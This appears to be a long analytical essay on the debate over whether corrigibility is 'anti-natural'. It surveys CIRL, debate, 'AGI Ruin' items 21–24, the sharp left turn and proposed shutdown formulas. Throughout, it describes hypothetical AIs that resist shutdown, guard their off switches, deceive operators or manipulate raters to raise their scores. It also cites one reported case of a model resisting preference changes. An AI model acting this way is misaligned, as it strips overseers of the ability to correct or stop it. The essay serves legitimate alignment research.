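Shah's evidence against the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework from Berkeley. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains that in CIRL the AI has to serve a person's utility function without having direct access to it. Shah said such an agent asks useful questions, avoids irreversible actions while it is unsure, and does things that are good on any reading of what people want. Because it does all this while maximising expected utility, he thought at least some corrigible behaviour must be compatible with powerful planning.

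He conceded at once that the agent would not let people shut it down. The agent treats an order to stop as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. Suppose again that a plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the operator, who says "stop" to 90% of bad plans and, by mistake, to 10% of good ones. If the agent was 60% sure the plan was good, hearing "stop" lowers its confidence to about 14%, and it stops. If it was 95% sure, its confidence falls only to about 68%. The plan is then still worth about +3.6 on average, so the agent carries on.

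Yudkowsky's main reply was that nobody knows how to write the starting beliefs that would lead such an agent from observing people to the right utility function. He argued that developers who could write them would not need corrigibility, and that an agent without them would behave well only temporarily. A weak agent might catch someone about to fall off a cliff, because saving the person is probably better than not on nearly any guess about its goal, but an agent that can reflect will notice that its long-term interests differ from ours. Yudkowsky said he too would ask questions and act cautiously if he woke up in an alien world, even though he was not corrigible.

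Soares restated the point for Shah, writing that corrigibility is for "surviving your civilization's inability to do the job right on the first ...". He added that a young, weak AI might accept corrections because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing good ends of its own, or because it has some other goal and calculates that refusing would risk a shutdown. People can't tell which from its behaviour at that stage.

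Ngo had a different objection to Shah's evidence. He argued that AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, has all the properties Shah had listed, with "winning" in place of "goodness": it sends out scouts, plays safe while it is unsure what will win, and makes moves that are useful in any case. Shah agreed that these properties follow from uncertainty about anything an agent cares about. He only wanted to show that an expected-utility maximiser can learn what people want and act on it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo all accepted this, which settled that point, but the framework no longer seemed to support corrigibility in Yudkowsky's sense.

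### What the word is for, and whose motive matters

Part of the trouble was the meaning of "corrigibility". Shah said that people at the Berkeley center had come to treat MIRI's corrigibility and Christiano's as separate concepts, and that he had slipped back into mixing them. Yudkowsky said that he had invented the concept and chosen its name from suggestions. He wanted it to mean whatever motivational properties keep a system from wanting to kill its makers when they haven't built it exactly right. His examples included having a low impact, not searching as hard as possible and letting people shut it down, and he added that some of these properties might be less anti-natural than others.

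After sleeping on it, Shah concluded that everyone had meant roughly the same behaviours but wanted them for different reasons. Yudkowsky wanted them so that people could survive mistakes, while others might want them as a way of homing in on a good goal. Yudkowsky didn't find the distinction useful, and he thought Christiano's 2017 post used "corrigibility" much as he did, unless he was "just reading my own face into those clouds". Soares did see a difference. As he understood it, Christiano's side hoped for an AI whose thinking is corrigible at every step, while MIRI was more interested in reconciling corrigibility with coherence. He thought someone with enough mastery of minds could plausibly build such an AI, but he had little hope of it in practice because ordinary training across many subjects favours thinking organised around a goal.

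Shah also made the anti-naturalness claim more precise by asking whether, if corrigibility is contrary to good planning, a much more intelligent human would be unable even to produce a plan to help an alien civilisation while remaining corrigible to the aliens. Soares answered that he would be capable of it but not motivated. Yudkowsky gave the same answer about the Babyeaters, aliens in his fiction who eat their own young. He would know how to serve them corrigibly and would do it for a large enough bribe, but otherwise he wouldn't want to, because he would rather they stopped eating babies.

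So Yudkowsky and Soares did not rule out that a powerful planner could make corrigible plans. Shah asked why it was then so hard to build a planner without the bad motive. Soares said that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit", and that the problem would be mostly solved once people had an optimiser that only produced plans for attaining a given goal corrigibly. This makes Yudkowsky's claim easier to defend, since clever people who could defer but don't are no longer counterexamples. But the claim also depends more on training, because the obstacle is now instilling the right motive, which is what Shah had been asking about.

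Shah said that their confidence confused him most. He usually agreed that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving each problem they raised, but not that people were almost certainly dead without a solution. Yudkowsky compared optimists to people who think a rocket explodes only if something unusual goes wrong, when rockets explode unless engineers constrain every part of them. Shah wondered whether the real crux was how much people can learn from systems they can still control. Yudkowsky answered that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

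### Supervising an AI by debate

On 13 November, Shah proposed that a person and an AI should together supervise another AI, so that the supervisor is always smarter than the system it supervises. His concrete version was debate, in which two copies of a network answer the same question and then argue. A human judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the copy that gave it. Developers would begin with theorems and factual questions, move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and finally ask what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

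Yudkowsky imagined the last stage as a string of DNA letters to email to a laboratory, with instructions for mixing the proteins that come back. Both AIs tell their judges that the other's plan is murderous, and the judges must decide what to do. Shah answered that if the training had generalised perfectly, a large tree of smaller arguments that people could understand would support the plan. Yudkowsky did not believe that debate would get that far. He expected that models trained on text and human ratings would be poor at designing nanosystems, and that an imagined successor of MuZero, which also learned by acting, would end the world first. Shah agreed that the simple text-only version would not be competitive. Yudkowsky was guessing about future models, and he allowed that relatively small changes in their design might invalidate his forecast, though he thought the changed systems would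 then be dangerous in the same way as MuZero's successor.

They spent longer discussing what such a model would contain. Yudkowsky argued that a model can't predict good scientific writing without something inside it that does science, and that people do science by setting themselves goals and working backwards from them. Shah accepted this, but replied that people pursue a prediction as a step towards some further goal, so the danger depends on what that goal is. He felt the argument was circular, because whenever he asked why the AI's final goal would be bad, he was told what a capable AI would do *given* a bad goal.

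Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then. He returned to the question on 21 February 2022, because he was unhappy that the series would otherwise end there, and gave two kinds of reasons. One extended the argument from evolution he had used with Ngo: an AI's abilities carry over to new situations much further than its agreement with the training target does. The other was that the target itself is flawed, because the people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic mistakes. Learning exactly what produces the ratings would be fatal, because the AI would learn those mistakes too and correctly conclude that it could raise its score by manipulating the raters or taking control of the ratings.

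Shah had hoped for an outcome between these two failures, in which the AI learns what the raters meant instead of the literal ratings. He had suggested that an AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, and that feedback might simply connect its goals to the right ones. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been the first to propose something like this, in about 2001, and had never found a reliable way to do it. Neither offered evidence on how often training would produce this outcome by luck, and the log ends without a reply from Shah.

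In the comments, Byrnes gave a more than 50% chance that straightforward debate training would produce an AI with destructive motives. Shah didn't think their views differed much. He said the chance for his own story could plausibly be 50%, or perhaps 30%, and that he had been looking for the argument that made Yudkowsky *nearly certain*.

### Two corrigibilities

The meaning of "corrigibility" came up again in a later comment thread. Simon Skade, who also took MIRI's side in the later exchange with Byrnes, suggested that Shah had got his idea of corrigibility from a paper on learned optimisation and not from Christiano. Shah denied this. He still thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky either meant quite different things by the word or disagreed about how hard corrigibility is to achieve, and that CIRL should "cast some doubt" on anti-naturalness. Skade replied that Yudkowsky would not call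 an agent corrigible if it accepts correction only until it knows better than its operators.

In his answer, posted by the end of May 2025, Shah agreed about the word and made his clearest concession, that it was "pretty plausible that shutdown corrigibility is especially anti-natural". He added that most CIRL agents would fail that test even at an early stage, as the agent that was 95% sure of its plan does.

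Shah's concession covers only a reliable willingness to be switched off. He did not extend it to corrigibility in Christiano's sense, and he remarked that most discussion of that sense doesn't emphasise or even mention shutdown. His optimism had never depended mainly on CIRL. He mostly pictured an AI that learns through gradient descent to *want* to be corrigible to its operator, which he thought feasible because corrigibility has a fairly clear boundary for an intelligent system to learn.

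He also said that he cared a good deal about systems around or somewhat past human level, "for standard bootstrapping reasons", meaning roughly that people could use them to help make the next ones safe. Yudkowsky could then be right about a full superintelligence without defeating the plan, as long as the earlier systems accept enough correction to be useful. But Skade pressed the point that people would need shutdown most if those earlier systems had picked up a wrong goal. In his view, people hoped corrigibility would keep working after something else in the AI had broken, whereas a CIRL agent whose goal had drifted would not want its operators to correct it.

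Shah answered that a smarter agent will still accept correction as long as the other side knows something useful. For example, parents are far more capable than their small children, but a parent who is accidentally hurting a child stops when the child cries. Skade replied that the crying informs the parent without changing the parent's aims, and that parents often override what a child says it wants. He agreed that people could still shut down a CIRL-like AI that is superhuman only in narrow fields and trusts them on wider strategy, but he doubted that such an AI would help much with solving alignment or with coordinating the world to slow AI down.

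## "AGI Ruin", items 21, 22 and 24: why trained deference was expected to break

Shah had wanted an argument that would make someone nearly certain that training gives an AI a bad goal, and the question was still open when the log ended in February 2022. Yudkowsky's next answer was *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on LessWrong on 5 June, which gave about forty numbered reasons to expect the first powerful AGI to kill everyone. After several attempts at a well-organised version, he posted it as a set of "individual rants".

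At the start of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky said he would accept an AGI that carried out some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof that it was safe or that it shared human values exactly. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the textbook would contain the simple ideas that work. Without it, they have to find those ideas before some careless developer catches up, and they have to be right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that will kill everyone if they have made a mistake.

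So showing that corrigibility is possible does not by itself contradict Yudkowsky. A critic also needs a reason to think that developers will achieve it in time, with methods they can test only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky wrote that some items on his list were enough by themselves to defeat whole classes of proposals, so refuting a few items does not refute the others. One commenter instead read the list as 42 statements that must all be true for humanity to be doomed, which would make doom unlikely.

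### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken goals

Item 21 is about what happens to an AI's mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot believes that a wet floor is as safe as a dry one. It skids and drops boxes, and training corrects the belief. If the robot can still learn after training, skidding on wet floors will continue to correct its beliefs about them.

The trainers wanted a robot that stops when told, but the robot learned to avoid bad marks instead, and it gets no such correction. It stops in every supervised test. When it ignores a call to stop on the unwatched night shift, nothing in the warehouse shows it that it made a mistake, and ignoring the call doesn't conflict with its goal of avoiding bad marks.

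Yudkowsky wrote that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at a goal that matches the trainers' wishes on the test cases and departs from them elsewhere. He thought there was something like a single answer to what the world is like and which actions have which effects, and that even a simple training process would push a system towards it. But utility functions can vary without limit, and many different ones are stable, meaning that an agent that reflected on its own utility function would keep it.

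In item 22 Yudkowsky gave a second reason. He thought that a fairly simple structure explains general intelligence, much as a few rules for adding digits and carrying let a child add numbers of any length, and that this is why a species shaped on the savannah could walk on the Moon. He saw no such simple core for alignment, and certainly none that gradient descent would find more easily than natural selection could have found the desire to leave many descendants. He concluded from the two items that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that once an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training, its good behaviour will not keep up.

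Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion before writing the list. He told Shah in November 2021 that he expected the optimisation to generalise and the corrigibility to fail, and in February 2022 he supported this with the example of evolution. The list also explains why the same thing should happen to a neural network. A later reviewer on LessWrong found even the conclusion new, and very important if true.

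Item 21 is right about the limits of testing, since no set of tests can distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour on all of them. But it doesn't settle which of those goals training will tend to produce, which was Shah's question. If the world exerts no pressure on goals, it pushes an AI neither towards a good goal nor away from one. Item 22's claim that alignment has no simple core would help answer Shah's question if true, but Yudkowsky supports it mostly with the example of human evolution, and Christiano disputed it for corrigibility in particular.

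### How much the human case proves

Natural selection favored reproduction, but the general intelligence it produced went on to invent contraception. In item 15, Yudkowsky wrote that people broke with the goal of reproduction very late and quickly, along with the arrival of many other new technologies, rather than soon after they took up farming. He therefore expected an AI's alignment to look sound for a long time and then fail in several ways at about the same time.

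Several commenters on *AGI Ruin* doubted that the comparison with evolution could support such a strong conclusion. One argued that people have had general intelligence only briefly, that the crude drives they inherited from simpler ancestors still more or less work, and that in a couple of million years nearly everyone might consciously pursue reproductive success. Another thought that, by the standard of natural selection, the result so far was not a disaster. The reply was that almost none of the world's eight billion people try to copy their own genomes directly, and that the richest places choose stable or shrinking populations.

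Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same case. Evolution used a few crude signals and still produced creatures that care about complicated things in the world, so an AI's goals could also be complicated even if its training signal is crude. Others agreed that this can happen, but answered that nobody knows how to use such a process to make a mind care about one particular thing chosen in advance.

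The most useful objection was that any successful alignment method will rely on some difference between AI training and evolution. Developers can look at what a system does, guess what might go wrong and change the training, and natural selection could do none of this. We can't learn from human evolution which of these abilities would make alignment succeed.

### Soares and the "sharp left turn"

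Later in June, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) built its own case around Yudkowsky's conclusion. Soares thought alignment was an ordinary scientific problem of a kind people have solved before, and he was pessimistic mainly because almost nobody seemed to be working on this part of it.

In Soares's illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains AIs in video games and simulations. The systems follow objectives written in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions well. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to work well in areas far beyond its training, a change Soares called the "sharp left turn". He said this need not involve an AI rewriting itself. He meant the kind of general ability that people have and chimpanzees lack.

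OpenMind had trained this system, among other things, to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely and to accept shutdown. Soares expected the first lesson to last because it makes the system's beliefs more accurate. He expected the second to fail, after which the AI would want to avoid shutdown and would deceive people if that helped.

He pictured good reasoning as a well that systems slide into from many directions, because many kinds of training teach the same habits of accurate thought. The AI's goal is a "free parameter" of this well, and nothing comparably strong pulls it towards what the developers wanted. These points restate items 21 and 22. He then added that as an AI slides into the well, it will see more clearly that staying switched on serves its goal, and this will overwhelm a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

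In a second post, on 12 July, Soares replied to imagined versions of other researchers and warned that he might be misstating their views. His imagined Evan Hubinger, based on a recent conversation, says that current methods make it hard to separate a system's values from its capabilities and from the way developers trained it. He concludes that developers need only find one training method that produces both and make it public, since nobody will want a misaligned AI. Soares answered that this makes an unsolved problem harder, because the method would have to keep every system aligned through the turn and then everyone would have to adopt it. He also saw no reason why values and capabilities should stay linked after the turn just because they are linked now.

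The imagined Vivek Hebbar made a sharper objection to item 21. If the trainers can judge results correctly, the AI learns from every correction both how to succeed and what counts as success, so enough corrections should make it both capable and aligned. Soares replied that this works only if all of an AI's gains come from training. Much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he expected an AI to pick up abilities in a similar way, without getting new information about what its makers wanted.

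Both positions could be right about different systems. If trainers score everything an AI learns from, it learns about the world and about their wishes together, as Hebbar says. If it spends a year reading and running experiments on its own, it learns a lot about the world and little about its trainers' wishes. Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and also set out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He attributed the disagreement partly to how much autonomy or supervision each side had in mind. He was mostly pessimistic but suggested some approaches that might work.

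The size of the leap also matters. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list proposed that developers raise an AI's autonomy a little at a time and use each generation to help supervise the next, so that good behaviour never has to generalise far. Someone replied that some abilities, such as remembering a multiplication table, grow smoothly, while others, such as seeing the rules behind arithmetic, arrive all at once. A network that memorises the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers improves one answer at a time, but a network that finds the method can do all of them, and longer ones too. The same person admitted that it wasn't obvious whether any of the abilities that matter for safety arrive all at once.

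Soares expected readers to call his view unfalsifiable. He wrote in a footnote that he would count good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way, and that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He found this property of his model inconvenient. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he could not say in advance which levels.

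*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and treats this as something MIRI had long predicted. A critic of the post complained that when such behaviour turns out to have another cause and an easy fix, people say the theory was only ever about superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because if resistance in today's models counts as evidence for the theory, an easy fix for it has to count as evidence against it.

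### Two ways to make a powerful AI safe

In item 24, Yudkowsky applied all this to corrigibility and divided approaches to alignment into two. The first is to build what he called a Sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want and can therefore act without accepting correction. He usually described its goal as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but still doesn't kill them and take over.

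He thought the first route hopeless at the first attempt because human values are too complicated and too strange. He was not just saying that nobody can write them down as code. He thought that the data, the learning method and the thing to be learned were all out of reach. The second route looked to him "less so than CEV, but still lethally unworkable", because corrigibility works against the behaviour that nearly any goal makes useful, such as staying switched on. (Item 23, about MIRI's failure to find a formula for shutdown, supplies part of the evidence.)

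Yudkowsky complained that people confuse themselves by moving between the two. For example, someone might say that an AI needn't learn human values perfectly because its operators can correct it, and then say that it would let them because a well-meaning AI would have no reason to resist. The first claim requires an AI that accepts correction even when its goal is wrong, but the second assumes that its goal is right. A version of this problem had come up in the exchange with Shah, because the agent that learns what people want accepts correction only until it is confident enough that it knows.

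The two routes could still be stages of one plan. Soares wanted the first AGI to have simple, limited goals that would end the period of acute danger, and then to hand the future over to some process that could work out what people value. The first powerful system would have to be corrigible, and the harder aim could wait. He agreed that corrigibility is plausibly much easier to get than a Sovereign. Somebody had suggested to him that a wide range of targets around being low-impact and deferring to operators may be acceptable, since an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to see that people don't want it to kill everyone. Soares said this was basically the idea behind corrigibility. But even with an easier target, developers would still need a way to point an AI at it and a way to tell where the AI is pointing after the turn.

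Soares thought that even pointing an AGI at a chosen goal was unsolved. He thought it would be an enormous advance to build one that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal that is easy to define and needs no corrigibility. Making two strawberries and putting them on a plate is harder, because the AI must also stop when it is done.

Yudkowsky's division leaves out an AI whose values are roughly right. At the start of the list he said he would settle for any survivors, so a Sovereign that got human values somewhat wrong but left people alive would be good enough by his standard. The only Sovereign he considers in item 24 is one that wants exactly what people want. He would presumably answer that a strong search turns small errors into fatal ones, as he argued about human ratings in item 20. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that item 24 doesn't argue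 for.

MIRI later published an edited version of the list on its own site, with a new introduction. It left the wording of items 21 to 24 almost unchanged.

### 222 + 222 = 555

At the end of item 24, Yudkowsky wrote that training an AI to be corrigible is like taking a system that has done arithmetic problems until it reflects the common core of arithmetic, and getting it to answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case. He thought training might achieve this for familiar problems, but that it would very probably break on new ones.

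He had used a similar sum for a different purpose in September 2021, when he told Ngo that people with the textbook from the future could build a superintelligence that believed that 2 + 2 = 5. In June 2022 he used the wrong sum to show what he expected to happen without the textbook, when developers have only training. According to a comment under the list, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, he had once asked people why it would be hard to make an AGI that believed that 222 + 222 = 555, but dropped the question after several of them disliked the framing.

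Suppose trainers drill a system until it always answers 555 when asked for 222 + 222. It still says that 221 + 222 is 443, that one more makes 444, and that 2 × 222 is 444. The trainers can patch each of these answers, but there are endless ways of reaching the same number. If the system accepts the exception as true, it can start from 444 = 555, subtract 444 to get 0 = 111, divide by 111 to get 0 = 1, and so prove that all numbers are equal.

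One reader who tried the question said, roughly, that arithmetic with this exception is useless, so a clever AI would invent a correct version for practical work even if it could never fix the original error. Another pointed out that the AI would keep seeing what happens when people combine two piles of 222 things. Its makers would have to protect the false belief from whatever parts of the AI learn from evidence or check for contradictions, and then protect those safeguards too.

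The arithmetic comparison holds for the coffee robot if its goal is coffee and its trainers have added a rule against touching the switch. A working robot delivers more coffee than a stopped one. Like 222 + 222 = 444, that is a fact the robot can work out in many ways. It may obey the rule and still send the person at the switch to lunch early so that no one stops it. This is a good reason not to trust a rule that runs against everything else the system is trying to do.

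However, a sum has one right answer whatever anyone wants, while disabling the switch is right only for a robot with a certain goal, and Yudkowsky himself had written in item 21 that goals have no single right answer. The robot with Byrnes's control score knows that disabling the switch would raise its chance of delivering the coffee, and it leaves the switch alone without miscalculating. Likewise, an actor whose script calls for "555" can say it at every performance for as long as he wants to stay in the play, and still add up his bills correctly.

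Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He wrote that developers are trying to give the AI an opinion on something about which the core of its reasoning was not previously neutral. That core is neutral about goals in general, but not about accepting shutdown, because almost every other goal counts against it. So if training misses deference even slightly and produces, say, a desire for good marks, guarding the switch is again the AI's best choice. This is a serious reason to expect near misses to be dangerous, but it is not evidence that an AI that does want to defer would reason its way out of deferring. The comparison makes that outcome look more inevitable than the argument shows.

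Later researchers have tried to avoid the special case, much as Shah had wanted to in 2021. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Max Harms proposed training an AI to defer to people as its only objective, without any moral values of its own. Such an AI would have no other goal to protect, and its trainers would reward it for being willing to shut itself down or give up power. Harms did not think current training does this. He argued that developers already reward models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, so even an AI built on his plan would need a different kind of training.

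*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people do if it is motivated to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that this motivation has to hold only on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. In terms of the sum, the answer 555 has to hold up under the questions people really ask, not under every question in arithmetic. The essay concedes that this leaves some of the standard worries unanswered. The weaker requirement helps most if an AI's work stays close to what its trainers could test, and Yudkowsky thought that no pivotal act would stay that close.

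## "AGI Ruin", item 23: the shutdown formula that MIRI did not find

Yudkowsky's pessimism about corrigible AI rests partly on item 23, which makes three claims. He wrote that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", because a machine that has been shut down can't bring you coffee or achieve almost any other goal. He reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that accepts being shut down but does not seek it. He also warned that many lines of reasoning against being corrected may first appear at high levels of intelligence. A reader could accept any one of these claims without the other two, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

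The claim that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning needs evidence about goals. The coffee robot shows that a machine whose only goal is coffee has a reason to guard its off switch. Extending this to almost every machine requires knowing what other goals those machines have. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals at once, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying switched on could then help with the coffee and still be the worse choice overall.

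Thorstad also examines a 2023 attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to count goals. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. Suppose an AI in a new situation can either shut down or go on to one of ten places that it can revisit for ever. For any goal under which shutting down is best, swapping the score of shutdown with the score of one of those places gives a new goal. The new goal fits the training just as well, but a patient enough AI with it stays on. Each goal that favours shutdown has ten such counterparts, so the AI shuts down at most about one time in eleven.

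Thorstad rejects the assumption. He thinks trained networks carry lessons over to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake merely because they have never seen one. This is a good reason not to treat all goals as equally likely. It doesn't show that training usually instils the goal the trainers meant, which was the dispute over items 21 and 22. The conflict claim is strong for an AI that has ended up with some goal other than deference, but we can't infer from it how often that will happen.

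Nobody disputes that MIRI failed to find a shutdown formula, but what that failure implies depends on how many people looked, how varied their attempts were, and whether the attempts failed for a common reason. Yudkowsky hedged his warning about high intelligence with "may", and obedience in weak systems can't refute it. The best evidence for it would be resistance to shutdown that grows with ability among models that had the same kind of training.

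### How much a failed search shows

In November 2021, a researcher asked in an online discussion why Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was unnatural. The researcher agreed that the existing proposals were fragile. Proposals that balance utilities depend on scores for events that never happen, while proposals that make the AI unsure of its goal need well-chosen starting beliefs and face the problem of fully updated deference. But the researcher thought people had done so little work on the obvious next steps that these failures were hardly evidence that corrigibility is unnatural.

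Others described unpublished attempts. One had tried to formalise corrigibility in August 2020 and got something "interesting but wrong". At a 2018 gathering of researchers from MIRI and Berkeley, the same person had proposed that a group settle the matter in two hours. Another said that people at the Berkeley center had spent perhaps five hours in meetings trying out definitions, without success. That person didn't think a few hours of meetings and a few unpublished attempts were much evidence that the problem was hard either.

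MIRI gave a fuller account of its efforts in the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces that account. The problem is to describe an AI that follows one utility function, U1, until somebody presses a button, and then follows another, U2. Adding a few lines of code to swap the two doesn't work, because an AI that can edit its own code will delete those lines. Another approach is to write the button into the goal and rescale U1 and U2 so that they are worth the same to the AI. This fails much as the fixed reward for shutdown did in 2015, because the two stay equal only until the AI's prospects change.

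MIRI held workshops on this puzzle with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody had a really good idea. MIRI does not claim that this exhausted the subject. It says that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, and that nobody offered the seven-figure salaries paid to people who make AI more capable.

MIRI's case depends more on the pattern of the failures. It argues that if there were a natural shape for a mind that lets people fix its mistakes, researchers could hope to find a simple mathematical version of it in toy models, and that the real world will only add complications. MIRI thinks each patch fails because it damages the AI's ability to steer towards what it values, and that this ability is about as hard to damage as the ability to estimate probabilities. It now regrets framing the problem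 as one about shutdown. The underlying question was how an AI could let people's answers change its preferences without removing the machinery that takes in those answers, manipulating the answers, or working out in advance what it will conclude and then ignoring people who say they made a mistake.

We learn more from several fixes that fail for the same reason than from the same number of unrelated failures, because another fix of the same kind will probably fail too. But these fixes all started from an agent that maximises expected utility, and a commenter on the restatement objected that the 2015 paper gave only weak reasons for considering no other agents. A second commenter said that a convincing record would be about twenty papers, each studying a different setting or weakening an assumption, with impossibility theorems and a catalogue of ways round them. He suspected that MIRI never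 wrote them because it really believed in its original setting.

The commenters also argued over whether that setting describes anything real. One said that the standard axioms of utility theory don't describe people, animals, companies or language models, and that they ignore the computation that decisions require. A defender compared the theory to Newton's account of gravity, which has limits but is still the best guide available. A third commenter said that being the best available is no reason to rely on a theory that often predicts badly.

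Another reader believed that the narrow puzzle already had a solution. He worked out an answer in a few minutes, and a researcher pointed out that it closely resembled Armstrong's utility indifference with a known correction for managing the news. The reader thought this approach removed any incentive to control the button, and he wondered why the book implied that the problem was open. A different commenter mentioned a proposal by John Wentworth that also reasons about what a button press would cause, instead of what it would be evidence for. "Corrigibility" (2015) treated maintaining the switch as the harder problem, so whether anyone has found the formula depends partly on whether the formula must also cover maintenance.

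### An agent that cares only about the near term

One commenter on "AGI Ruin" thought MIRI's list of failures left out myopic agents, which never give up a reward now for a larger one later. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was among the researchers studying myopia. A myopic agent could reason about consequences as well as any other, but it would have little reason to try to survive.

Suppose the coffee robot makes a cup a minute and values each cup at a tenth of the one before. All its future cups together are worth about 0.11 of the cup it could make now. If disabling the switch takes a minute, the robot would give up a whole cup to protect a ninth of one, so it leaves the switch alone even when it is certain that somebody is about to press it. A robot that values each cup at 99% of the one before counts its future as worth 99 cups. It disables the switch once it puts the chance of a press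 above about 1%. (If disabling the switch took no time at all, even the short-sighted robot would do it.)

The short-sighted robot will also never spend a minute cleaning the machine so that it works tomorrow. Most research pays off late, and one reply asked which pivotal act this weaker AI was supposed to perform. The commenter who suggested myopia had offered it as a partial answer and listed open problems, including the need for better tools to inspect a network's internals and check whether it is really short-sighted.

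Another critic doubted that training would produce such a short-sighted agent. Even to handle a rock for a second, a mind has to model it as an object that lasts, and the critic thought that getting things done similarly requires thinking about the future. The critic considered a short-sighted agent possible but "very unnatural", because the first thousand programs anyone finds that think about the long term will also care about it. The commenter replied that a machine that prefers one paperclip now to a hundred later is no stranger than the usual paperclip maximiser, though he granted that nobody knows how to train either on purpose.

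The example does show that corrigibility in item 23 conflicts with caring about the future, not with consequentialist reasoning as such. Yudkowsky could accept this with little change to his position, since he thinks an AI able to save the world will need long-term plans.

### Planning for a world in which the switch does nothing

In a design called counterfactual planning, the agent still plans for the long term but judges its actions in an altered version of the world. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify how the model it plans with should differ. It works out the best action for the altered world and takes that action in the real one.

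For the coffee robot, the designers could specify a world in which pressing the switch has no effect. In that world, leaving the switch alone yields 1 and disabling it yields 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. In the real world the switch still works, and the robot stops when someone presses it.

The designer told a reader that he might agree with item 23, depending on how Yudkowsky defined corrigibility and consequentialism. He said people can interpret his agents as non-consequentialist because the design raises the question of which world's consequences should count. The reader answered that AI will need consequentialist reasoning to go beyond human ability. A network trained on everything people have written couldn't solve quantum gravity in one go, the reader said, and would have to search, get feedback and try again. The designer largely agreed. His agents do search for actions that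 lead to highly scored outcomes, so they look consequentialist in the sense that matters for item 23, but this agent has no motive to guard its switch.

He thought that meeting the 2015 definition would place little or no burden on developers of current systems, provided they avoided some reinforcement learning methods that he considered unreliable anyway. His best guess was that the burden would stay small for AGI if people build it with similar methods. He expected other parts of alignment to be demanding, such as checking that an AI's inventiveness benefits people instead of exploiting loopholes in its reward.

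The design makes the robot plan with a model that its designers know to be false, so it won't arrange for someone else to finish the coffee if it has to stop. In the simple version above, it also has no reason to replace a worn relay, since the relay makes no difference in the world it plans for. The designers also have to find the switch in the robot's model to alter it, which is much easier in a model with labelled parts than in one that a large network has learned.

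### Leaving successors out of the definition

The 2015 paper requires a robot to install off switches on the machines it builds, but neither a short-sighted robot nor one that plans for an altered world has a reason to do so. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a 2024 post, proposes dropping this requirement. It reduces corrigibility to one condition, that the agent doesn't resist being shut down or having its goals changed. The writer agrees with MIRI that this condition is anti-natural, because no simple ranking of end states captures it, but says that the rest of what people want from a corrigible AI can go straight into its utility function.

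The post grants that building a machine nobody can stop would be a disaster, but so would starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth. All three do damage that people can't undo, so an AI that favoured low-impact, reversible outcomes would have a reason to avoid them, whether or not an off switch was involved. Researchers call the general problem safe exploration.

This change would fix a fault in utility indifference. Under the 2015 formula, the robot expected to score 0.001 higher by leaving its relay broken, because the correction term made up for any loss that came after the button was pressed. Suppose the ordinary score, which applies when nobody presses the button, also drops by 0.01 whenever people can't stop the robot. The correction term doesn't make up for that loss. The robot therefore replaces the relay, because it expects 0.999 if it does and 0.99 if it doesn't.

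Separating the problems leaves a second one to solve, which is how to measure reversibility. The writer had no method ready and knew of hardly anyone working on it. One commenter asked how anybody could tell, from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years, whether someone had manipulated him in 2032. The writer answered that the right tools don't exist yet, and that low impact would have to prevent manipulation only for as long as people needed to turn a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one. Even so, the separation is useful because a shutdown proposal no longer has to fail just because it doesn't address successors.

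The writer also objected to the requirement that an agent must not try to get itself shut down, since people may sometimes want an AI to ask for shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement too, for an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe. The requirement, which MIRI states in a parenthesis in item 23, makes the formula harder to find than some critics think necessary. It still has a purpose, because an AI that gains from being switched off may frighten people into switching it off.

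### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Elliott Thornley has developed the most detailed alternative. In *The Shutdown Problem*, an early version of it, he argued that denying AI agents the means to resist shutdown would be hard and would make them less useful, because those means include web browsers, text channels and robot limbs. He looked instead for preferences that would leave an agent both willing to shut down and good at its work.

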